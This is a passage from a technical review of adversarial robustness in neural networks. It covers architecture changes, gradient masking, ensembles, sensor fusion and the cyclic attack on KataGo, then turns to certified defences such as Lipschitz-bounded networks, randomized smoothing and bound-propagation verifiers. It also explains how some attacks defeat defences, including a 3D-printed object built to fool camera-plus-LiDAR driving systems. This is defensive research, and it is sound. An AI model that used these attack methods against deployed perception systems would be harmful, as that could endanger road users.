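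The last change was to the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a sharp corner at zero. Peng and colleagues replaced it with SiLU, whose graph has a similar shape but is smooth. The table shows the four changes added one after another.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ten-step attack, 4/255) |
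|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| + deeper, narrower stages | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| + gentler, wider stem | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| + SiLU | 62.02% | 39.65% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose, clean accuracy by 6 points, whereas raising the weight in TRADES increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. The gains from the separate design changes overlap, though. Postponing the second reduction added 2.5 points to the original network, but the whole new stem added only 1.0 point once the stages were deeper.

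The researchers then trained larger networks with stronger methods and tested them with AutoAttack, allowing perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Network | Standard design | Redesigned | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.96% | 44.14% | 9.18 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 39.78% | 46.26% | 6.48 |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-101-2 | 42.00% | 48.94% | 6.94 |
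| CIFAR-10 only | WideResNet-70-16 | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| CIFAR-10 + 1 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10 + 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

On ImageNet, the redesigned ResNet-50 was more robust than a standard WideResNet-101-2, which has nearly five times as many weights. This is strong evidence that design affects robustness on ImageNet. The researchers chose their settings using the same images on which they reported results, but a gain of 9 points is too large for that to explain.

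On CIFAR-10, the largest network's gain from the redesign shrank as the training data grew. With the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues generated, the gain was 38 test images out of 10,000, which could be sampling error. Adding those 50 million images to training with none raised the standard design's score by more than 20 points. Smaller networks gained more from the redesign. With a million generated images, a redesigned network of 37 million weights scored 65.11%, slightly more than a standard network with 267 million.

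The stem is probably one reason for the difference between the datasets. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so networks for them rarely shrink the image at the start and have less to gain from a stem that shrinks it more gradually.

### Smooth activations and normalization

The case for smooth activations goes back to *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020). ReLU's gradient jumps where its input crosses zero. Xie and colleagues argued that this harms adversarial training by giving worse gradients to both the attack that generates the training examples and the weight update. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

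Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how smooth the function should be. They measured how sharply it bends by the largest value of its second derivative. One family they tested is

σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx)), with largest second derivative α/2

Setting α to 1 gives SiLU, also called Swish, whose bend has a sharpness of 0.5. As α grows, the bend gets sharper and the curve approaches ReLU, whose corner counts as infinitely sharp. In tests with two network designs, three training methods and two datasets, robustness peaked at sharpness values between 4 and 10. A small network on CIFAR-10 reached 54.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with a sharpness of 7, compared with 51.4% for ReLU and 51.7% for GELU, another popular smooth function.

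Each setting had only one training run, but two other families of curves gave almost the same results at a value of 7 (54.6% and 54.5%), so the gain is probably not due to luck. Yu and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that the right amount of bending makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights, which helps a network do well on new images. But they measured this sensitivity in networks with standard training, so the measurement supports their explanation of adversarial training only indirectly.

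Tests of SiLU and ReLU conflict. SiLU beat ReLU by 3.5 points in Peng's test on ImageNet but lost to it by 3.3 points in Yu's test on CIFAR-10. SiLU has the same curvature in both tests, so curvature can't fully explain the results. The conflict fits an earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that the benefit of an activation function depends on other training settings. Developers should retest the activation function for each new dataset and training method.

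Normalization layers rescale a network's internal values to keep them in a convenient range. The usual kind, batch normalization, uses the average and spread of the current batch during training and stored averages afterwards. Adversarial images produce different averages from ordinary ones, so a network trained on both rescales them with a compromise that suits neither. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) takes these layers out. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of image had 59.3% clean accuracy and 13.6% robust accuracy with batch normalization. A version designed to work without it had 74.1% and 23.6%. The robust accuracies were measured with a gradient attack, and AutoAttack might lower both. Peng's networks kept batch normalization, so the two gains may not add up.

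### Convolution against attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention, a calculation that updates each patch with information from all the others, weighted by what the patches contain. A convolutional filter combines information only from neighbouring positions. Attention can therefore learn more kinds of relations, but it has to learn from data what is built into convolution, such as that nearby pixels tend to be related.

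For years the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 were convolutional. Wu, Song and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025) that transformers had overtaken them. All the networks in the table were trained with TRADES and Wang's 50 million generated images.

| Network | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
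|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, standard | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-70-16, Peng's redesign | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Transformer, base size | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Transformer, large | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Transformer, base size | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Transformer, large | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The headline result is in the last row, but it compares a network trained for 10,000 passes with one trained for 2,000. After equal training, the base transformer led the redesigned WideResNet by only 0.24 points. Changing a single setting, the TRADES weight, from 3 to 5 had a larger effect, lowering the transformer's score from 71.31% to 70.98%. The transformer's more convincing advantages are its clean accuracy, which was about a point higher, and its efficiency. It has a third as many weights and does a little over half as much computation per image.

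Wu and colleagues also show why earlier attempts had failed. They trained the base transformer with different shares of generated images and tested it with a 40-step gradient attack. Its robust accuracy rose from 56.9% with only real images to 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated. The transformer also needed a different training algorithm. Its clean accuracy was only 75% with the one normally used for convolutional networks, whereas a WideResNet did about equally well with both. A researcher who replaced a convolutional network with a transformer but kept the same training would have concluded that attention was bad for robustness.

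### Gains that shrink under stronger attacks

Some newer designs withstand a simple gradient attack much better than they withstand AutoAttack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) insert a small module near the end of a network. The module divides the channels into two groups and uses the strength of the channels to compute a factor between 0 and 1 for each group. It can then weaken the channels by multiplying them by one minus the factor, or strengthen them by multiplying by one plus the factor. Training rewards the network for doing better with the weakened channels than with the strengthened ones, and the finished network uses only the weakened version.

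On CIFAR-10, the module raised the robust accuracy of a small adversarially trained network from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack. The researchers also tested the trained network with the module switched off:

| | 20-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the module | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with the module, then switched off | 51.56% | 46.72% |
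| Trained with the module, left on | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Leaving the module on at test time added 7.1 points against the simple attack and about half a point against AutoAttack. Its main effect there is therefore to make the simple attack less effective, while many of the errors that attack missed remain. Most of the real gain came from the extra training objective. A developer could keep that objective and leave the module out of the finished network, losing about half a point against AutoAttack.

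Automated design has a similar problem, because a search favours designs that do well on whatever score it uses. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) evolved networks by repeatedly altering a design, training the variants for up to half an hour each and keeping the best. They used standard training so that any robustness would come from the design. They scored each variant by its accuracy on clean images and on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. Stronger attacks would have reduced every variant's accuracy to almost zero, making it impossible to tell which designs were better.

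With longer standard training, the winning network resisted the single-step attack on 47.9% of the images it had classified correctly, but on only 0.13% under an attack with 20 gradient steps. The researchers then adversarially trained both the winner and the network the search had started from. Against the kind of attack it was meant to resist, the winner did worse than the starting network. It kept 40.4% of its correct answers under AutoAttack, while the starting network kept 47.1% with about an eighth as many weights. The winner did better against changes limited by ℓ2 distance, 71.0% to 60.8%, but that test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Valentim and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that the larger network needed its own training schedule.

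### Claims of robustness without adversarial training

If a network's design alone could make it robust, developers would not have to run an attack at every training step. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) introduced the most prominent recent design of this kind. Its units are small arrows that rotate, and over several steps each arrow pulls its neighbours towards its own direction. A disturbance that turns a few arrows should fade as their neighbours pull them back. Two versions trained only on clean images reached 58.9% and 51.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

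In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) first trained a network with oscillating units to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trained it to classify. They report 76.63% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 75.28% for the top entry on RobustBench. They also report using 358 times less training computation than the network that entry is built on. An ordinary ResNet-50 with the same preliminary training scored 0.2%, so any robustness comes mainly from the oscillating units.

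The figure depends heavily on the choice of attack. The arrows start in random positions, so the network can give different answers to the same image. AutoAttack has a version for such networks, which averages the gradient over repeated runs (20 here) but uses only two attacks, both gradient-based. The researchers also ran other tests on the network. It classified 86.8% of unaltered images correctly.

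| Attack on the oscillating network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack's version for random networks | 76.63% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps, five restarts | 76.10% |
| Images made to fool a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The most successful attack worked without access to the network. The white-box attacks, which had that access, should have done at least as well, so they must have missed many errors. Such a gap is a standard sign of gradient masking. The true robust accuracy can't be higher than 70.59%, and counting an image as safe only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks would probably lower the figure. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may also reduce it. An obvious attack to try is transferring adversarial images from a second oscillating network, which should resemble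 the target far more than a ResNet-50 does.

The result is also fragile. The successful network uses two-dimensional arrows. With four dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 92.1% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Two further runs listed with identical settings scored 75.9% and 30.1%, so either the table contains a mistake or training sometimes fails for no visible reason. A developer using this design would have to test every trained copy. Even so, 70% accuracy on transferred adversarial images is far higher than an undefended network usually achieves, and the idea is worth testing with a proper adaptive attack.

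Ordinary networks can also become slightly robust without adversarial training if training continues long after test accuracy has levelled off. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that a few internal values become very large at about the same time. They saw this in convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models. Their explanation is that a network with ReLU behaves linearly until some unit's sum crosses zero, and a very large value keeps most sums far from zero. A small change to the input therefore rarely makes the network switch to different behaviour.

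When the researchers set the four largest values in a small vision transformer to zero, the share of predictions that an attack left unchanged fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random values made almost no difference. But zeroing the largest values also lowered ordinary accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so part of the drop may reflect general damage. The attacks were also weak. On handwritten digits, the attack budget was 0.03, a tenth of what Madry and colleagues used for adversarial training. The finding may help explain why some designs resist attack better than others, but it doesn't give developers a substitute for adversarial training.

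### Parts added after training

MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues published in 2024, modifies a network that has already had adversarial training. For each channel, a program computes the average value μ and the standard deviation s over the training images. The modified network then replaces a value a in that channel by

μ if |a − μ| ≤ k · s, and leaves it unchanged otherwise

where k is a small number chosen so that clean accuracy hardly changes. If a channel has an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and k is 0.2, every value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2.0. A value of 2.6 stays as it is. The idea is that small deviations from the average carry little information about the image but give an attacker many places to add small changes.

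MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, the leading result. That figure may be inflated by gradient masking, because the output is constant inside the band and the gradient there is zero. On CIFAR-100, a stronger attack lowered the MeanSparse network's score from 44.78% to 42.25%. That is slightly below the 42.67% that a standard WideResNet-70-16 scored under AutoAttack, although the stronger attack might lower that figure too. The CIFAR-10 result may hold up better, but its lead of 1.6 points is smaller than the 2.5-point drop on CIFAR-100.

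### Combining a standard and a robust model

MixedNUTS (Bai et al., 2024) takes a weighted average of the probabilities that a standard network and a robust network assign to each label, without changing either network.

Suppose a classifier averages the outputs of a robust network and a standard one, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. An attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the standard network gives "dog" a probability of 99%, while the robust network gives "cat" 85% and "dog" 10%. The weighted average is about 51% for "cat" and 46% for "dog", so the classifier still answers correctly. On an unaltered photograph of a cat, the robust network might wrongly give "dog" 50% and "cat" 40%. If the standard network gives "cat" 98%, the average corrects the mistake.

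This works only if the robust network has high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong. If it had given the attacked cat image only 60% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", the standard network's answer would have won after averaging. Robust networks tend to be more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and MixedNUTS increases the difference by applying a nonlinear function to the robust network's scores before averaging. Neither network needs further training.

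On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. MixedNUTS therefore makes almost a third fewer errors on ordinary images, and its robust accuracy is less than one percentage point lower, but it must run two networks for every input. For a detector whose operator worries about false alarms, this is one of the more attractive trade-offs in the field. Testing it requires an attack on the whole combination, because an attacker who knows about both networks will try to make the robust one less confident and the standard one confidently wrong at the same time.

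### Ensembles and multiple sensors

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, often by majority vote. Suppose an attack fools each of three models on 20% of inputs. If their errors were independent, two or more would be wrong on only 10.4% of inputs. If all three failed on the same inputs, the vote would still be wrong on 20%, the same as a single model, while using three times the computation.

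The models in an ensemble rarely make independent errors under attack, because adversarial inputs often transfer from one model to another. An attacker can also target the ensemble's vote by following the gradient of the models' average score towards changes that hurt all of them. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied combinations of weak defences and found that an attacker who knew about the combination could still defeat it with small changes. An ensemble helps most when its members fail for different reasons. Three phishing detectors that all read the company's name from the page share a weakness, even if their networks are very different. Three detectors that separately check the page, the age of the web domain and the sender of the link are much harder to fool together.

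Combining different sensors can make a system harder to fool, because an input that confuses one sensor may not affect another. A sticker on an object may confuse a camera, but it doesn't change the object's shape, which lidar measures with laser pulses. However, lidar can't read road signs, so it can't check the camera's reading of an altered sign.

The rule for combining sensors also determines which errors an attacker can cause. Suppose each of two sensors misses 5% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian on 1% of empty roads, and their errors are independent.

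| Rule | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports a pedestrian | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Brake only if both do | 9.75% | 0.01% |

No simple vote between two sensors protects a car against both missing pedestrians and braking for nothing. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian, an attacker has to fool both sensors to make it miss someone, but only one to make it brake for nothing. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect a pedestrian, the attacker has to fool only one to make it miss someone, but both to make it brake for nothing.

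Attackers can also fool both sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues optimised the shape of a 3D-printed object so that driving systems combining cameras and LiDAR failed to detect it. An object's shape affects both what a camera sees and how laser pulses bounce back, so the attackers could influence both sensors by changing the shape alone.

### New defences against an old attack in Go

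The board game Go is a useful test of design and training together. The attacker can play any legal move, so no perturbation budget is needed, and the result of the game shows whether the attack worked. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays far better than any human, but researchers found that a much weaker program could beat it with a cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then slowly surrounds it. KataGo evaluates the group as safe until it is too late to save it, which amounts to a false negative. Amateur players have learned to win the same way.

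In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by replaying the old attack and by training new attackers against each defended program.

As one defence, KataGo's developers trained the Go program on positions that people had constructed from cyclic attacks. The program could then withstand the original attack, but a newly trained attacker still beat it in most games by using a variation of it that the positions hadn't covered.

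Another defence was to repeat adversarial training in rounds. An attacker learned to beat the current program, the program trained against that attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the improved program. This is Madry's training loop applied to game playing, except that each attack takes a whole training run instead of a few gradient steps. The program learned to withstand the attackers it had trained against, but a newly trained attacker still won most of its games.

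The remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. In a convolutional network, information about a large ring of stones has to pass through many layers to cross the board, which seemed a plausible reason for KataGo's mistakes about rings. A vision transformer lets any two points on the board exchange information within one layer. The researchers trained the transformer to a superhuman level, but attackers trained against it beat it too, so convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness.

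Most of the reliable new attacks were still forms of the cyclic attack. The defended programs had learned to recognise particular examples but not the general rule about surrounded rings, which human players can grasp from a few games. The new attackers did need more training than the original one had needed against the undefended program, which could be useful to a developer with a fixed opponent. But Go should be an easy case, because it has exact rules, unlimited practice games and a program that is already superhuman. A spam filter or malware detector has none of these advantages, so its developers have even less reason to expect that a new architecture, or training on known attacks, will stop the next attacker.

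## Networks whose resistance can be proved

A defence that has only been tested against known attacks may still fail against a better one. A certificate rules this out for one input at a time, because it is a proof that no change within a stated distance of that input, called the certified radius, alters the model's answer.

The proof shows only that the answer doesn't change, and that answer can be wrong. For example, a detector that passes every file has an unlimited certified radius but catches nothing. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and for which the proof holds at a given distance. A model's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack.

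In use, an operator sees only the input that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. A certificate for that input is still useful, because if its certified radius is 0.3 and the attacker moved it by less than 0.3, the original input lies within the radius and the model would have given the original the same answer.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

One way to get certificates is to limit how fast a network's scores can change. The Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. In a network with K = 1, moving the input by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 moves the list of output scores by at most 0.1.

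The certified radius then depends on the margin, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, defines as the top score minus the highest other score. To change the answer, an attacker has to close the margin m. The shortest way is to lower the top score by m/2 and raise the runner-up by m/2, which moves the scores by

√( (m/2)² + (m/2)² ) = m / √2

Since the scores can't change by more than the input does, no input change smaller than m/√2 can alter the answer, where m is the margin between the top two scores. A margin of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.35. If the scores can change by up to K times as much as the input, the radius is m / (√2 · K).

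*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing K exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on large networks. Researchers instead multiply the constants of the separate layers, which gives an upper limit on K that can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4, and the certified radius shrinks to a quarter of what the true constant would give. Over dozens of layers, such errors can make the certified radius too small to be useful.

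The remedy is to build the network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) do this in *LipNeXt* with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect lists of numbers without changing the distances between them. They also prove that a convolutional filter on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. Their network therefore replaces convolutions with shifts that move some channels one position sideways, up or down. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels, which never increases the difference between two values. The network has no attention layers, because nobody has a simple way to limit how much they increase distances.

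An ordinary training update would stop a matrix from being orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues instead multiply the matrix by a small rotation. They can approximate this rotation with a few matrix multiplications, and they correct the accumulated rounding error once per pass through the data. This made it feasible to train networks with up to 2 billion weights, whereas most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million.

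On CIFAR-10, a version with 512 million weights, trained partly on generated images, has a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. On ImageNet, the largest version has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 0.14. An earlier network with 86 million weights reached 40.7% at the same distance using generated images, so the gain from a much larger network is modest. These distances are small. A change of 0.14 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each colour value by about 0.65/255, less than one brightness level.

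The great advantage of these networks is fast certification. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such work, a certificate requires a single forward pass because the margin is already in the network's output.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an input, classify each copy, and take the most common answer. The noise on each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the leading answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the certified ℓ2 radius is

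R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here a share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the "malware" side, the boundary is 1.16 away. Moving the input 0.5 towards it lowers the malware vote to about 91%, and the vote reaches one half only at 1.16. With any other classifier that starts with the same vote, the malware vote falls no further than this, so the formula holds whatever the network's design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

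Nobody can calculate the true probability, so a program estimates a safe lower limit for it from a sample. The sample size therefore caps the radius, even when every copy gets the same answer. If 100,000 copies agree and the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. With 100 unanimous copies the cap is 1.5σ, and a cap of 4σ would take more than 200,000.

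More noise raises the cap on the distance that can be certified but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet in 2019, a ResNet-50 with noise of σ = 0.25 had a clean accuracy of 67% and certified 49% of images at a distance of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and the network certified 12% of images at a distance of 3.

Newer versions, as *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes, add noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier not trained on noisy images. The proof still holds because it treats the denoiser and the classifier as one model, but it doesn't cover denoising a single copy without the vote. This method lets developers use very accurate classifiers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used one that correctly classifies 88.6% of ImageNet images before smoothing.

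Two papers improved on the standard version of this method on CIFAR-10. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports that its method uses much less computation and raises certified accuracy by up to 6.4 points, with the largest gain at a distance of 0.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that adding an adversarial objective to the classifier's training raises certified accuracy by 2.7 points at a distance of 0.75 and 3.8 points at a distance of 1.

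Smoothing takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies. An answer without a radius needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but on 12% of images the vote was too close to give one. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

An attacker can exploit these refusals. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius can't alter the winner, but it can bring the vote close enough to a tie that the program often gives no answer. The operator can block the unanswered inputs, which causes false alarms, or let them through, which causes misses.

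### Bound propagation and branching

A verifier takes a trained network and tries to prove that no permitted change to the input alters its answer. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest values each unit can take.

Suppose a detector has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units, u and v. It flags an input when the score is above zero:

u = ReLU(a − b)

v = ReLU(a + b − 1)

score = u − v + 0.05

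A harmful input has a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, so u is 0.2, v is 0 and the score is 0.25. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.1, which puts a between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.5. Then a − b lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does u. The sum a + b − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, v lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible score seems to be

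0 − 0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15

This result doesn't prove that the detector always flags the input. It doesn't show that an attack exists either, because the calculation combined the lowest u, which occurs at a = 0.5, with the highest v, which occurs at a = 0.7, and a can't have both values at once.

Better verifiers keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so v is at most 0.5 × (a + b − 0.8). Since a − b is never negative here, u is exactly a − b. Substituting both into the score gives

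score ≥ 0.5a − 1.5b + 0.45

The right-hand side is lowest at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, where it equals −0.05. This limit is closer to the true value but still below zero.

Branching finishes the proof by splitting the problem into two cases at the corner of the second ReLU. If a + b − 1 is zero or less, v is 0 and the score is at least 0.05. Otherwise, v equals a + b − 1 and the score simplifies to 1.05 − 2b, which is also at least 0.05 because b can't exceed 0.5. The detector therefore flags the input under every permitted change.

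The first hidden unit needed no split because its sum never changed sign. Each unit whose sum can change sign may double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce over a billion. Good verifiers tighten the limits first and split only where they have to. Given enough time, a complete verifier will find either a proof or a working counterexample, but this can take far too long.

An annual contest shows the state of the art. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It combines linear limits of the kind described above with branching, and runs on a graphics processor. The second-place verifier settled 3,108. Its developers wrote most of it with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 over two months.

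Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or without a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an unfinished tool gave 955, partly because a bug spoiled its counterexamples. Rounding is also a problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

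### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Verifiers work much better on networks trained to be easy to verify. One common method calculates the interval limits during training and rewards the network for keeping the worst-case score correct. Ladner and colleagues give results for seven-layer networks trained partly this way. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for two similar methods, STAPS and SABR. The table compares these with an adversarially trained network and the other two routes.

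| Images and distance | Network | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Seven-layer network | 83.5% | 66.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | STAPS | 79.8% | 62.7% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Seven-layer network | 57.2% | 35.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SABR | 52.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Best adversarially trained network | 93.6% | – | 75.3% |
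| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.42 | *LipNeXt* | 92.7% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | *LipNeXt* | 41.0% | 22.4% | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Smoothed ResNet-50 (2019) | 57% | 37% | – |

For SABR at 8/255, certified accuracy is only 0.4 points below accuracy under attack, so nearly all the network's robustness can be proved, but the network isn't very robust. Training that makes a proof feasible has so far produced far less accurate networks than adversarial training. A new attack would have to take about 40 points off the adversarially trained network before the certified one did better, and the certified one would still get 43% of ordinary images wrong. AutoAttack typically took only a few points off the better adversarially trained networks, so at 8/255 I would choose adversarial training unless a proof were compulsory.

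The case for certificates is stronger at 2/255. The seven-layer network's true robust accuracy is known only to be between 66.0% and 72.6%, because the verifier timed out on 6.6% of the images after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version had higher clean accuracy, 85.4%, but lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of its images, so the wider network may be more robust.

A certificate for ℓ2 distance also covers sufficiently small ℓ∞ changes. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.43 (2/255 times the square root of 3,072), so *LipNeXt*'s certificates at 0.42 cover nearly all changes of up to 2/255 per value. To cover 8/255, it would need a certified radius of 1.74. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that the same conversion, applied to smoothing, has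 given some of the best certified results for ℓ∞.

On ImageNet, the smoothed network from 2019 certified more images at a distance of 1 than *LipNeXt* did in 2026, and it had about one-eightieth as many weights. But each certificate took 100,000 passes through the network and had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

| Route | Cost of one certificate | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded network | One forward pass | 2 billion weights |
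| Randomized smoothing | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 passes | Any classifier that can run that often |
| Complete verifier | Seconds to many minutes, sometimes without a result | 138 million weights, on 18 selected problems |

The 138-million-weight network in the last row is an old ImageNet classifier, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties the contest set for it. Some of these properties allowed changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel. Newer designs are harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the contest have only about 70,000 weights each and correctly classify roughly 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

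### Small distances and real attacks

A certificate offers little protection against an attacker who makes changes larger than the certified distance, and the phishers' blurred logos and missing company names are much larger changes than any in the tables above. Even the largest certified distance for *LipNeXt* on ImageNet is small. An ℓ2 distance of 1 spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each colour value by 0.66/255, about a sixth of the change usually allowed in adversarial training. The same distance concentrated on 100 pixels could change each by about 25 levels.

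The permitted changes can also be defined by camera movement instead of pixel distance. One contest problem set tests whether a robot's vision system still recognises an object after the camera moves or turns slightly, which is much closer to what happens in a building. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. But the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

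Verification is more convincing when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, using five numbers that describe the two aircraft. Someone can specify ranges of these numbers and prove that the advice is acceptable throughout them. Early attempts at such proofs took between seconds and days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties within about two minutes each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The counterexamples are also useful, because each is a specific situation in which the network violates its specification.

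Malware detectors fall in between. The contest included three, with up to 1.5 million weights and about 4,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all 150 problems, 121 of them with a proof, which is much better than the results for photographs. But the proofs cover only inputs within a numerical limit, not malware whose author has rewritten large parts of the program.

A proof's permanence matters most when an organisation can't keep retesting its model. No future attack can invalidate a correct certificate, whereas AutoAttack lowered the published robustness figures for nearly every defence it was tried on. A developer could also accept certified answers automatically and send the rest to a slower check. This would help only if the certified radius covered the changes attackers make and most ordinary inputs could be certified.

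### Text and guard classifiers

One way to certify text classifiers is to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and verify a classifier that reads it. For a contest problem set called safeNLP, researchers took sentences from medical queries and from questions about whether a chatbot is human. They wrote variants of each sentence with the same meaning, embedded each variant as 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A verifier had to prove that a small network gave the right label everywhere in the box. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662.

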